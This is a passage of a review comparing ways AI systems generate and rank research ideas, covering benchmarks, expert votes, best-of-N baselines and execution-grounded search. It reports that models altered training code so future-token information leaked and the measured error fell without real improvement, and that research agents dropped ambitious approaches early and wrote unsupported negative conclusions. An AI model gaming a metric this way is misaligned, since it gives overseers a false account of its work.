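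The liver study gives weak evidence about how often drugs work in the organoid assay. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs and highlighted five types with significant effects, three of which they already knew to work. Most of the panel did not stand out, but the panel was not a random sample of plausible epigenomic drugs, so it can't serve as the missing control.

Each control would rule out a different alternative explanation. Testing low-ranked candidates would show whether higher-ranked ones do better in the lab. Testing random candidates from the same pool would show how easy the assay is to pass. Testing a list that Gemini produced from a single prompt would show whether the agents and the tournament add anything. They might not when the question is as narrow as "which epigenomic targets might reduce fibrosis?" Testing experts' own lists would show whether the system improves on current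 practice.

Tests of ranked hypotheses need a control for human selection. Oncologists chose five of 30 leukaemia candidates, so they, rather than the ranking, may have identified the good drugs. To separate the effects of ranking and expert choice, a laboratory could take one set of candidates from the top of the ranking and another from the bottom, then test some picked by experts and some picked at random from each set. If the experts' picks succeeded equally often in both sets, the ranking added little to their judgment. If the random picks from the top succeeded more often than those from the bottom, the ranking helped identify good drugs.

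Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones, though not impossibly large. If 20% of candidates would pass the assay and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, as in earlier examples, about 44% of drugs from the top tenth of the ranking would pass. Detecting this difference from randomly chosen drugs with 80% power would require nearly 60 drugs in each group. Gottweis and colleagues consider large-scale laboratory validation infeasible, which is fair for organoids and even more so for patients, but the leukaemia test is much simpler because it measures cell viability with an automated plate reader.

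The published cases may also be a favourable selection. Google tracked Elo ratings for 203 research goals, but the *Nature* paper reports laboratory tests for only three projects. The hit rate across all the system's ideas that people have tested experimentally could be higher or lower than in these three, and estimating it would require a record of unpublished failures.

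## Controlled comparisons with single-prompt ideation

None of the drug studies tested what a plain prompt would have suggested, but several computational studies gave single models and multi-agent systems the same task. The largest gain was on the *Reconstruction* benchmark, where a pipeline of four models recovered published research ideas at 2.4 times the rate of the best single model. In a study with human experts, one agent framework clearly improved on its base model, but most of the others made little difference or produced worse ideas. Hardly any of these comparisons gave both sides equal compute.

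### Recovering ideas from reference lists

Chen and colleagues built *Reconstruction*, introduced in the first section, from 643 papers. These were oral presentations from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and articles from five Nature journals covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. The models had to recover each paper's idea from only the titles and abstracts of its earlier references, without web search.

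In the single-model condition, each of seven models generated five hypotheses per paper in one call. The other six models then compared each hypothesis individually with the real paper's title and abstract and judged whether both described the same core idea, not just the same topic. The match rate is the share of hypotheses that pass this test.

One of the papers measured how much language models memorise, in bits per parameter. Given the paper's references, the model Kimi K3 proposed training language models on random sequences, which can be learned only by memorising, and counting the bits they store. The judges unanimously called this a match. Another paper tracked how a magnon condensate, a quantum state of magnetic waves, acquires a common phase. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed making two such condensates interfere with each other, and the judges unanimously rejected this as a match because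 it addresses a different question.

Single models had match rates between 3.4% and 15.0%, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average across the six fields, at 13.3%.

The pipeline used the four strongest models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. After the review and revision described earlier, it ran one contest for each of the five numbered slots, with one hypothesis from each model. Each contest was a full round robin, because the four entries played three rounds without a rematch, though Chen and colleagues call it a Swiss tournament. The two models that wrote neither hypothesis judged each match, with the pair presented in both orders.

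The judges were instructed to pick the hypothesis that better fitted the idea implied by the references, and not to favour novelty for its own sake. These instructions suit the benchmark, but guessing what a paper proposed is a different task from choosing the most promising research.

| Field | Papers | Best single model | Pipeline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 120 | 9.3% | 22.9% | 2.5 |
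| Astronomy | 85 | 15.5% | 36.5% | 2.4 |
| Chemistry | 105 | 16.8% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Materials | 117 | 15.4% | 40.1% | 2.6 |
| Medicine | 78 | 15.8% | 41.6% | 2.6 |
| Physics | 138 | 15.8% | 36.4% | 2.3 |

The single-model figures in this table are slightly higher than those above because only the other three pipeline models acted as judges. The pipeline averaged 36.0% across the six fields. For all papers combined, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 2.3 to 2.6, so chance in which papers the benchmark includes does not explain the gap.

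Memorisation doesn't explain the gap either, although it may raise every score. The memorisation paper in the example above had been available as a preprint since 2025, so Kimi K3 could have seen it in training. Chen and colleagues separated the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, their estimate of the latest training cutoff among the models. On these papers, the pipeline averaged 31.1% and the best single model averaged 12.4%.

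The reference lists also help in a way that no date cutoff can remove. Researchers choose their references knowing what they have proposed, so the list points towards the idea, and a scientist still looking for a direction does not have such a list.

### What selection alone could have achieved

Chen and colleagues also examined how much of the gain could come from keeping five hypotheses out of twenty. They took the unrevised hypotheses from the four models' single calls, arranged them in the same five slots, and calculated how different ways of picking five would have scored. These figures pool all 643 papers, so the pipeline's rate is 35.6% here rather than 36.0%.

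| How the five hypotheses are chosen | Match rate |
|---|---|
| One at random from each slot | 12.3% |
| All five from the best single model in each field | 14.6% |
| The best one in each slot, with the answer known | 30.8% |
| The pipeline, with review, revision and contests | 35.6% |
| The best five of all twenty, with the answer known | 44.5% |

Random choice does worse than the best single model because it often picks a hypothesis from a weaker one.

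If the pipeline had only selected among the unchanged hypotheses, it could have scored at most 30.8%, the score from keeping the best match of the four in every contest. It scored 4.8 points more, so something besides selection must have contributed.

These 4.8 points are about a fifth of the pipeline's 23.3-point advantage over random choice. Factors other than selection probably contributed more than this, because the contest judges didn't know the answer. If the judges achieved half the gain of perfect choice, selection would raise the match rate from 12.3% to about 21.6%, and other factors would account for the remaining 14 points.

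Revision is the most obvious source. A reviewer running on another company's model may notice a gap that several references point to but the hypothesis misses, and the proposer can then revise the hypothesis to address it.

But the pipeline's hypotheses were also longer, averaging 114 words against 56, which may have given the judges more chances to find the paper's core claim. For example, Kimi K3's pipeline entry on memorisation distinguishes three kinds of stored information and includes a plan to measure how each depends on four properties of the model and its training. Chen and colleagues haven't yet repeated the comparison with hypotheses of equal length.

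They also name the judge panels as a possible cause. The Claude and GPT judges are more lenient, and no model judges its own hypotheses, so a hypothesis by Kimi K3 faces both lenient judges while one by Claude faces only one. This could distort the comparison with a single model if the winners come mostly from Kimi and GLM. It should matter less for the 30.8% ceiling, because there too each hypothesis was scored by the three pipeline models that hadn't written it.

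The pipeline also appears to have drafted its own twenty hypotheses instead of reusing those from the single calls, so the ceiling strictly applies only if both sets of drafts were equally good.

The last row of the table shows that selection alone, without any revision, could have reached the pipeline's score. A judge who could pick any five of the twenty unrevised hypotheses, regardless of slot, would need to capture about 72% of the possible gain to reach 35.6%. That would take a very good judge, but the benchmark results don't rule out the possibility.

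### More matches on the same papers

The pipeline more than doubled the match rate, but its share of papers with at least one match was only slightly higher, at 57.1% compared with 55.1% for the best single model in each field. In chemistry and medicine, the pipeline was slightly behind.

Dividing the match rate by this share gives the match rate on papers with at least one match, which was about 62% for the pipeline's hypotheses and about 26% for the single model's. The pipeline mostly produced more versions of the right idea on papers where a single model would also have found it once.

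The design encourages this repetition. A model that writes five hypotheses in one call has to make them distinct, but hypotheses from different models can repeat one another. The five contests use the same references and criterion, so the same idea can win several of them. The contests also can't select the paper's idea if none of the models proposed it.

If five hypotheses each had an independent 14.6% chance of matching, at least one would match about 55% of the time, which is what the single models achieved. With a 35.6% chance each, at least one would match 89% of the time. The pipeline reached only 57.1%, partly because its winners repeat one another and partly because some papers are much easier than others.

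The 57.1% figure may be slightly low. Each judge skips the hypotheses it wrote, so on average it scores fewer than four of the pipeline's five winners but all five of a single model's hypotheses. The pipeline therefore has fewer chances for a match.

Whether the pipeline helps therefore depends on how a scientist uses the list. If they can test only one of the five hypotheses and pick it at random, the pipeline raises their chance of picking a match from about 15% to 36%. They gain almost nothing from it if they read all five and can recognise the right one.

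In more than half of the cases, a single call already produced the paper's idea among its five suggestions, but the models did not indicate which one it was. Review and selection may help with elicitation by identifying it.

### Controls that *Reconstruction* lacks

The pipeline used far more compute than the single models. Each slot requires six matches with four ballots each, which makes 120 ballots per paper, and every ballot prompt includes the reference list. The reviews and revisions add to that. A single model reads the list once. With the same compute as the pipeline, it could have written hundreds of hypotheses.

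Chen and colleagues plan a best-of-20 control in which one model writes all twenty hypotheses and the review, contests and judging stay the same. A score close to 36% would mean that mixing models adds little, while a score that stayed near 15% would mean that the differences between the models matter a great deal.

People still need to confirm that the hypotheses the judges counted as matches express the papers' ideas, and the longer hypotheses make this check more important. Chen and colleagues also chose the four models by their scores on the same papers, which may slightly inflate the pipeline's results.

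Nine of the ten researchers work at Prentis AI, and the pipeline is part of AI-Professor, the idea-generation system the team is building. They disclose the missing controls, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

### Expert votes in *Ideation Arena*

Experts can credit good ideas that nobody has published, which a test based on matching published papers would miss. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked 105 computer science researchers to compare pairs of proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on proposals from 14 language models and five agent frameworks, judging overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

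Each framework ran on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, so its proposals can be compared with those of the same model on its own. Every system received the same titles and abstracts, taken from the references of a published paper, and none could search for more. This meets the first section's condition that a model given a plain prompt should receive the same literature as the system it is compared with.

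The table shows ratings for overall quality, fitted with a Bradley–Terry model and converted to the Elo scale, and the average number of tokens per proposal.

| Framework | DeepSeek V3.2: rating | DeepSeek V3.2: tokens | GPT-4o: rating | GPT-4o: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 15,000 | 830 | 14,000 |
| AI-Researcher | 1,277 | 99,000 | 972 | 75,000 |
| Virtual Scientists (VirSci) | 930 | 49,000 | 843 | 33,000 |
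| ResearchAgent | 911 | 119,000 | 839 | 88,000 |
| SciMON | 872 | 33,000 | 728 | 32,000 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 821 | 105,000 | 675 | 77,000 |

AI-Researcher improved the proposals of both DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o. Its 177-point lead over plain DeepSeek V3.2 means experts are expected to prefer its proposal about 73% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The other four frameworks made DeepSeek's proposals worse, and experts are expected to prefer VirSci's to the plain model's only about 27% of the time. With GPT-4o, VirSci and ResearchAgent made almost no difference, and SciMON and MOOSE-Chem did worse than the plain model.

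Using more tokens did not reliably produce better ideas. ResearchAgent used eight times as many tokens as DeepSeek alone but was rated 189 points lower. Choosing a better model also took far fewer tokens than adding a framework. GPT-5.1 alone had the highest rating, 1,294, and used only 23,000 tokens per proposal.

The frameworks kept different steps for this test. AI-Researcher generated several candidate directions, selected one and wrote it up as a structured proposal, which is close to best-of-N. VirSci kept its team discussions, and ResearchAgent kept its reviewing agents and repeated scoring. The framework that relied most on generating and selecting candidates did best, while discussion and repeated critique helped little or did harm. With only five frameworks, this pattern could easily have another cause.

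One possible cause is presentation. Overall ratings followed specificity ratings especially closely, and AI-Researcher's format calls for detailed methods. Between systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. After Chen, Zhao and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.84. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole ranking, but individual systems could still have moved several places.

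The frameworks also ran without parts their designers considered important. SciMON ran without the retrieval that supplies its inspirations, and MOOSE-Chem, a system built for chemistry, had to propose ideas in computer science. The test fairly compares ways to organise a model's work on fixed information, but it is weaker evidence of how well the complete systems perform.

Experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, but the ranking hardly changed when the researchers left out a random half of the experts. In small pilot studies with four experts each, AI-Researcher also beat plain DeepSeek V3.2, by 311 points in biology and 190 in physics. The two systems' confidence intervals overlapped in physics but not in biology.

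The votes also provide a test of 14 model judges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with the experts on overall quality most often, at 72.6%, and GPT-4o least often, at 59.5%. Agreement was higher than in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, but the task was easier because many pairs came from systems of very different quality. A tournament within one system has to rank ideas that are much more alike.

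### Five workflows, including an imitation of Co-Scientist

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compares five workflows, including one modelled on Co-Scientist. Six experts each rated five anonymous proposals, one from each workflow, on a scale from 0 to 5. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this benchmark.

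| Workflow | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist style: agents debate in a simulated lab meeting | 4.17 | 3.00 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| GPT Deep Research: divides the problem into subquestions | 3.83 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: reads many abstracts and looks for gaps | 4.17 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Sakana AI style: mutates a population of ideas | 3.50 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 3.33 |
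| Reflection: drafts, criticises and revises | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The Co-Scientist-style workflow came first overall, but by only one point. Its 18 individual ratings add up to 66, and those of GPT Deep Research add up to 65.

The workflow was also much simpler than Google's. A principal investigator, a methodologist, a sceptic and a literature expert discuss the problem, and a scribe writes up the plan. Saraogi and colleagues don't describe an Elo tournament, so the result can't show whether ranking helps. Gemini 3 Pro matched the simulated lab meeting on novelty by reading a large set of abstracts and revising its proposal.

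In the table of results, Gemini 3 Pro and the imitation of Co-Scientist scored 4.17 for novelty, while GPT Deep Research, the workflow that decomposes problems, scored 3.83. But the abstract credits the 4.17 to "decomposition-based and long-context workflows", and Zhao and colleagues repeat this.

The low scores for reflection suggest that self-criticism can't fix a dull first draft. The evidence is weak, because each workflow received only six ratings and at least two workflows ran on different models. The benchmark also has no single-prompt condition, so it can't show whether any of the five workflows improves on a plain prompt.

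Zhao and colleagues include plain prompts in tests of their own workflow, IdeaSpark, which searches the literature, diagnoses an unsolved problem, develops one candidate idea and checks it against earlier work. They took 100 problems from ICLR 2026 papers and had automated judges compare IdeaSpark's ideas with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the workflow. IdeaSpark's ideas had the highest average quality in all 21 fields. The judges rated plain GPT-5.5's ideas as very novel but scored them much lower on quality.

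IdeaSpark develops a single candidate, so its gain did not come from a tournament. Literature search and structured guidance may be enough to raise a model judge's scores. No human experts rated the ideas, so the result is much weaker evidence than the votes in *Ideation Arena*.

### More critics and more rounds

In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (SIGDIAL 2025), Ueda, Hirota and colleagues changed one feature of the critique process at a time. Every version used GPT-4o-mini, and each prompt included ten papers on one of seven topics. In the simplest versions, a single model either only proposed ideas or also criticised and revised them. Other versions added up to four parallel critics, up to four rounds of revision, or specialist roles such as a physicist. The ten versions produced 7,000 ideas in total.

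Revision made the ideas more varied. A similarity filter kept 69% of the ideas from the plain prompt, 77% after one round of self-criticism and 86% after four rounds. With three parallel critics it kept 80%, and adding a fourth critic did not raise the share further. Some of this increase may come from added detail, since the filter rates two versions of the same idea as less similar once each has its own experimental plan.

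The effect on quality was close to zero. Ueda and colleagues had GPT-4 compare proposals from each version with proposals from one round of self-criticism, then counted how many of the top-ranked proposals came from each side. A version of equal quality would get half the places. The version with a specialist critic did best, with 55% of the top ten, or about 38 of 70 places over seven topics, where chance would give 35. The version with three rounds got 52%, and the one with three parallel critics got 41%.

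This tournament did not include the plain prompt, so the study can show that elaborate critique is no clear improvement on simple self-criticism, but not that self-criticism produces better ideas than a single prompt. Ueda and colleagues also conclude that varied critics make proposals more feasible, although the tournament measured only which idea GPT-4 preferred. They acknowledge that the study has no human ratings.

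In the ablation described earlier, by contrast, Chen and Zhang found that a single agent with planned searches produced more novel and varied ideas than a team. But the single agent's results declined over successive rounds while the team's improved, so the outcome of a comparison could depend on how many rounds it runs.

Agents may produce less varied ideas when they read each other's work. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent reads the discussion so far before it contributes, and an editor then merges everything into one proposal. An early suggestion can influence all the later ones. Critics who work in parallel without reading each other's comments avoid this problem, at least until the reviser combines their advice.

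### Tests with equal budgets

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a useful yardstick for what a multi-agent system's budget could buy in simpler ways. Suppose one method makes n independent attempts at a task and another makes m, and each keeps its best. All n + m attempts come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best overall. The first method therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which gives odds of n to m and an Elo lead of

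400 · log₁₀(n/m).

If a method always selects its best attempt, every tenfold increase in budget adds 400 Elo points, whatever the distribution of its attempts' quality. No judge of research ideas can always identify the best attempt.

In *Ideation Arena*, AI-Researcher used 6.7 times as many tokens as plain DeepSeek V3.2. That is enough for six plain attempts, with some tokens left for choosing among them. If the best of the six were always chosen, it would lead a single attempt by 311 points. If quality follows a normal distribution and a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality chooses the attempt, the lead is only about 100 points. AI-Researcher's actual lead of 177 lies between the two. Noise in the experts' votes would shrink both calculated leads, so AI-Researcher may well beat best-of-six selection by a weak judge, but nobody has run that comparison.

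Some systems have a much larger budget advantage. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reports the cost per topic of several ideation systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Its own system costs about as much as ResearchAgent and more than 30 times as much as the idea-generation stage of the second AI Scientist. For the same money, a researcher could run that stage 30 times and gain about 590 points, if they could perfectly identify the best result.

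A best-of-N baseline should use one judge to select ideas and another, preferably human, to score them. If the same scores were used for both, picking the highest-scoring of three ideas would raise the baseline's average score by about 0.85 standard deviations, even if the scores were unrelated to quality.

Access to literature needs to be controlled as carefully as the budget. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) keeps the prompts, output format and scoring the same, but has the model read a fixed collection of papers in one setting and gather its own evidence in the other. This separates the effect of literature search from the effects of critique and ranking, which multi-agent systems often combine with it.

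*CuriousTogether* (2026) accounts for token use by dividing each method's score by the number of tokens it used. On hypothesis generation, groups with one curious agent often offered the best balance between quality and token use. But this measure ranks a method that scores 50 with 1,000 tokens above one that scores 90 with 2,000, even if a scientist would willingly use the extra tokens to get the better hypothesis. The measure also doesn't show what an agent working alone would have done with a group's larger token budget.

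Outside ideation, tests with equal budgets mostly find little or no advantage for multiple agents. *PACE* (2026) collects such comparisons from many studies. On two benchmarks of software and command-line tasks, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents with the same number of iterations, although each comparison used only 20 tasks. In the one exception, debate beat majority voting by 1.3 points at similar compute, and a method that merges several models' answers beat it by 2.7. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the results may not apply to research ideas.

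Even an equal budget is hard to enforce. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and a sequence of agents the same budget of thinking tokens for questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 55.1% correctly as a single agent and 50.7% as a sequence. With 100 tokens, the sequence led by 46.2% to 33.3%. But the sequence also wrote 527 visible words per question, compared with the single agent's 138, so it had probably moved some of its thinking into the answer. The paper compares requested budgets because it found the reported token counts unreliable.

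An ideation study would face the same difficulty and would also have to count the tokens its judges use. Measuring both methods' costs in money avoids some of these problems when they use the same model at the same prices.

### What each study held constant

| Study | Held constant | Left to vary | Who judged the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reconstruction* | Papers and reference lists | Models (four against one), candidates (20 against 5), length, revision, compute | Language models, by comparison with the real paper |
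| *Ideation Arena* | Base model and literature | Tokens (up to eight times as many), length, number of candidates | 105 computer science researchers |
| Saraogi and colleagues | Number of proposals shown to each expert | Models, literature and compute; no single-prompt condition | Six experts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Research problems | Literature search, guidance and compute | Language models |
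| Ueda and colleagues | Base model, topics, source of papers, ideas per trial | Compute; plain prompt absent from the quality test | GPT-4 |
| *AgentIdeaBench* | Prompts, output format and scoring | How the model gets its literature | An ensemble of three critics |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Base model and token prices | Cost (more than 30 times as much as the cheapest system) | Not relevant to the cost comparison |

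## What happens when the chosen ideas are carried out

The comparisons of ideation methods in the previous section all scored written proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for the same ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Later studies automated the experiments and tested hundreds or thousands of ideas, so a system could choose ideas by their measured results.

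### Forty-three ideas put into practice

The ideas came from the 2024 study of new ways to prompt language models. Human experts wrote 19 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent generated 24. Each of the 43 researchers named the topics they wanted to work on, and Si and colleagues assigned them a random idea from those topics without revealing who had written it. This kept people within their expertise but stopped them from picking the most attractive idea.

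The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each generated one. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, but only one of them stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

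Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after execution:

| Criterion | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Generated ideas: before | Generated ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
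| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The generated ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every criterion before execution and lower on every criterion afterwards. The final gap could be due to chance, since none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. There is much stronger evidence that the generated ideas' scores fell further. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas (p = 0.004). Stricter reviewers in the second round can't easily explain this difference, because they scored both sets of ideas.

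Careless execution is also an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for generated ones) and gave both sets the same average score for code quality.

### Flaws that appeared only in execution

Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. A generated method called Empathetic Cascading Networks, for example, did not clearly improve on a simple prompt asking for empathy. Another method turned out to need too much computation. Reviewers also noticed weak baselines, unusual metrics and missing ablations, although the person who ran the experiments may have caused some of these faults.

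Other problems were already in the proposals. One generated idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the speaker information its experiments needed. An agent that looked up the datasets could have caught both errors before any experiment. A literature check could not have established how well the empathy method would work.

Six generated ideas included evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the planned study with native speakers was a major reason for its high excitement score. Excluding the six ideas didn't change the main result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the fall in scores.

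### What the study shows about automated ranking

The agent had ranked its proposals in a Swiss tournament, so the study shows what kind of idea can pass automated ranking. A person may also have influenced the selection. The 24 generated ideas had an average overall score of 5.38 before execution, closer to the 5.34 for the ideas Si picked by hand in 2024 than to the 4.85 for the tournament's choices.

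The study did not include ideas generated from a single prompt or ideas that the tournament ranked low. The low-ranked ideas might have done even worse than the chosen ones, which would mean the ranking helped, or they might have done just as well.

The experts' scores from before execution give some indirect evidence of how well expert opinion predicts results. Among the generated ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09, and for excitement it was −0.32. Among the human ideas, the overall correlation was 0.16. With only 24 generated ideas, the 95% confidence interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so expert opinion could still be moderately useful. However, many systems test a judge by its agreement with experts, and these results give no sign that even perfect agreement would lead it to pick the ideas that work.

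All the ideas were prompting methods that one person could test within three months. The gap could be larger or smaller for research that needs new data, long training runs or laboratory work.

### Choosing by experimental result

A system can carry out its ideas and keep those that work instead of relying on opinion. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch, which made mathematical advances by having a language model write programs and an automatic evaluator test them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to two problems in training language models.

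The pre-training problem was to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to the lowest possible prediction error in 25 minutes. The post-training problem was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved more math problems. For each idea, a language model wrote the code changes, and an automated system ran them on graphics processors (GPUs) and recorded the result.

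The evolutionary search began with a batch of 80 ideas for pre-training or 50 for post-training. In the next round, half of the new ideas combined strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of combinations grew in later rounds. The system used measured results to decide which ideas to build on, without a judge comparing the written ideas.

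| Problem | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach a target error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training figure is the best score from students on a Stanford course, while the human pre-training figure comes from a public speed contest. The search therefore matched a good student on post-training and was far behind specialists on pre-training. Its 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation questions, so luck may have contributed.

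Si and colleagues also compared the search with best-of-N. GPT-5 generated 80, 160 and 240 pre-training ideas with each method, and the search was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. Both methods ran the same number of experiments, so revising ideas based on their results helped more than generating additional ones. The comparison covers only one model and one problem, and it is weak evidence about revision in Co-Scientist, where the feedback is usually a model's critique instead of a measurement.

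The winning ideas refined existing methods. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler version of the GRPO objective worked better for its problem, then tuned the numerical settings. Claude 4.5 Opus changed the small model's architecture and settings, and averaged several saved versions of the model. People had already chosen both problems and the measures of success, so the search did not include choosing a research question.

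### How selection by results can reduce diversity

Choosing ideas by their results can reduce their variety, just as choosing them with a model judge can. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving over ten rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Diversity fell much further when Si and colleagues used the results to train the idea generator, a version of Qwen3-30B, through reinforcement learning. On the post-training problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each round did not improve. On the pre-training problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end. One replaced a standard component of the model with a similar one, and the other averaged saved versions of the model.

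The reward explains much of this. A proposal whose code failed scored zero, and proposals that followed longer reasoning failed more often. Suppose one idea reliably reaches 50% accuracy, while another reaches 70% half the time and crashes otherwise. The safe idea has the higher average reward, 50% against 35%, so training favours it, even though a researcher who can try both several times would prefer the risky one.

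Giving models less information about a task can preserve variety in their proposals. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used five models to generate proposals for 12 scientific tasks, including analysing gene activity and planning spacecraft trajectories. When they withheld part of the task description, the proposals repeated one another less often. The average performance of the top 1% of proposals also rose from 0.524 to 0.571, on a scale where 1 is the best result any proposal achieved, but this gain is uncertain because the standard errors were about 0.04.

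### When a system can afford to run its ideas

The pre-training search covered 800 ideas. At 25 minutes on eight GPUs each, the runs took at most about 2,700 GPU-hours. People would have needed about 40 working years to carry out the same ideas at 103 hours each, the average in the 2025 study.

Short training runs make this possible, but they only measure small-scale results. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best methods also help larger models or work on other datasets. Doing so would require the long runs that the small experiments were meant to avoid.

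The measurement must also be hard to cheat. During early development, models changed the training code several times in ways that let information about future words leak into the predictions, which lowered the measured error without improving the model. In response, the researchers locked the evaluation settings and tested predictions one token at a time.

Many fields have no quick and reliable test of this kind. Xu and colleagues note that laboratory experiments can take months, so a system that proposes hundreds of drug targets has to discard most of them untested. Ranking written ideas therefore matters most in fields where the ranking is hardest to check.

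### Running ideas whatever their rank

When experiments need few resources, researchers can at least measure how much a ranking misses. Xu and colleagues ran 5,783 test proposals regardless of rank, then asked several judges to discard the bottom half and counted how many of the best-performing 5% survived. Discarding at random would keep 50% of them. A language model trained on the results of earlier proposals kept 82%.

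Under the joint normal model from earlier sections, keeping 82% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the selector's scores and true performance. The prompt-based judges, including one that used a six-round Swiss tournament, kept fewer of the best proposals. Showing a judge the results of four similar proposals didn't help significantly.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a tournament's ranking predicts results, and it suggests that training a selector works better than more elaborate prompting. But the trained selector learned from 40,733 other proposals on the same 12 tasks, or about 3,400 per task, and a laboratory that can run that many experiments on one question has less need for a selector. All the judges also saw the code for each proposal, which judges in a tournament of written hypotheses don't have.

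*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) comes closest to comparing a tournament's choice with a model's first idea. Its system improves a machine-learning program one change at a time. At each step, a model proposes five changes, a judge compares every pair in both orders, and the system runs only the winner. Running the winner worked better than running the first proposal. With the same number of training runs, the full system, which also uses a memory of earlier attempts, beat the standard loop on a small language model, image classification and time-series forecasting.

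The budgets were equal only in the number of training runs, because the tournament also used tokens to propose and compare the extra changes. Counting only training runs is reasonable when training takes far more compute than judging. The changes were small adjustments to working code, meant to improve a measured score, which is a much narrower task than choosing between research directions.

When shown one change that had worked and one that hadn't, the judge picked the successful one 79.5% of the time, excluding pairs where its answer depended on the order in which they were shown. On a slightly larger set, its accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start of a project to 56.9% after three or more successful changes, even though it gave a clear answer more often. Showing it the results of similar past attempts restored its accuracy to 83.5%. A tournament whose judge isn't shown earlier experimental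 results may therefore become less useful as a project advances.

### Dropping good directions too early

Choosing a good idea achieves little if the agent later abandons it for a bad reason. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Because people supplied the questions, the study tests how agents choose among ways to answer a question, not whether they can find a good question. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

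The authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The main problem was how the two agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had to build a detector for when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The other planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours.

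If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one negative result will abandon 70% of its good ideas, however well a tournament ranked them. A memory like EvoScientist's could pass such mistakes on to later projects.

The agents didn't correct these choices when criticized. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, but they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

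The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Even so, the study suggests that a research agent needs to make good choices throughout a project, and a tournament held before the first experiment covers only the first of those choices.

### The missing experiment

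No published study appears to have carried out a model's first idea and its tournament's winner for the same research goals at equal total cost. A direct test would use one model, the same literature and four ways of choosing an idea for each goal:

- The model's first answer to a single prompt.
- Best-of-N with one scoring prompt and the same total budget as the full system.
- The winner of the full system's tournament.
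- A random idea from the same tournament.

The random idea would test the ranking, and best-of-N would test whether the full system is worth its cost.

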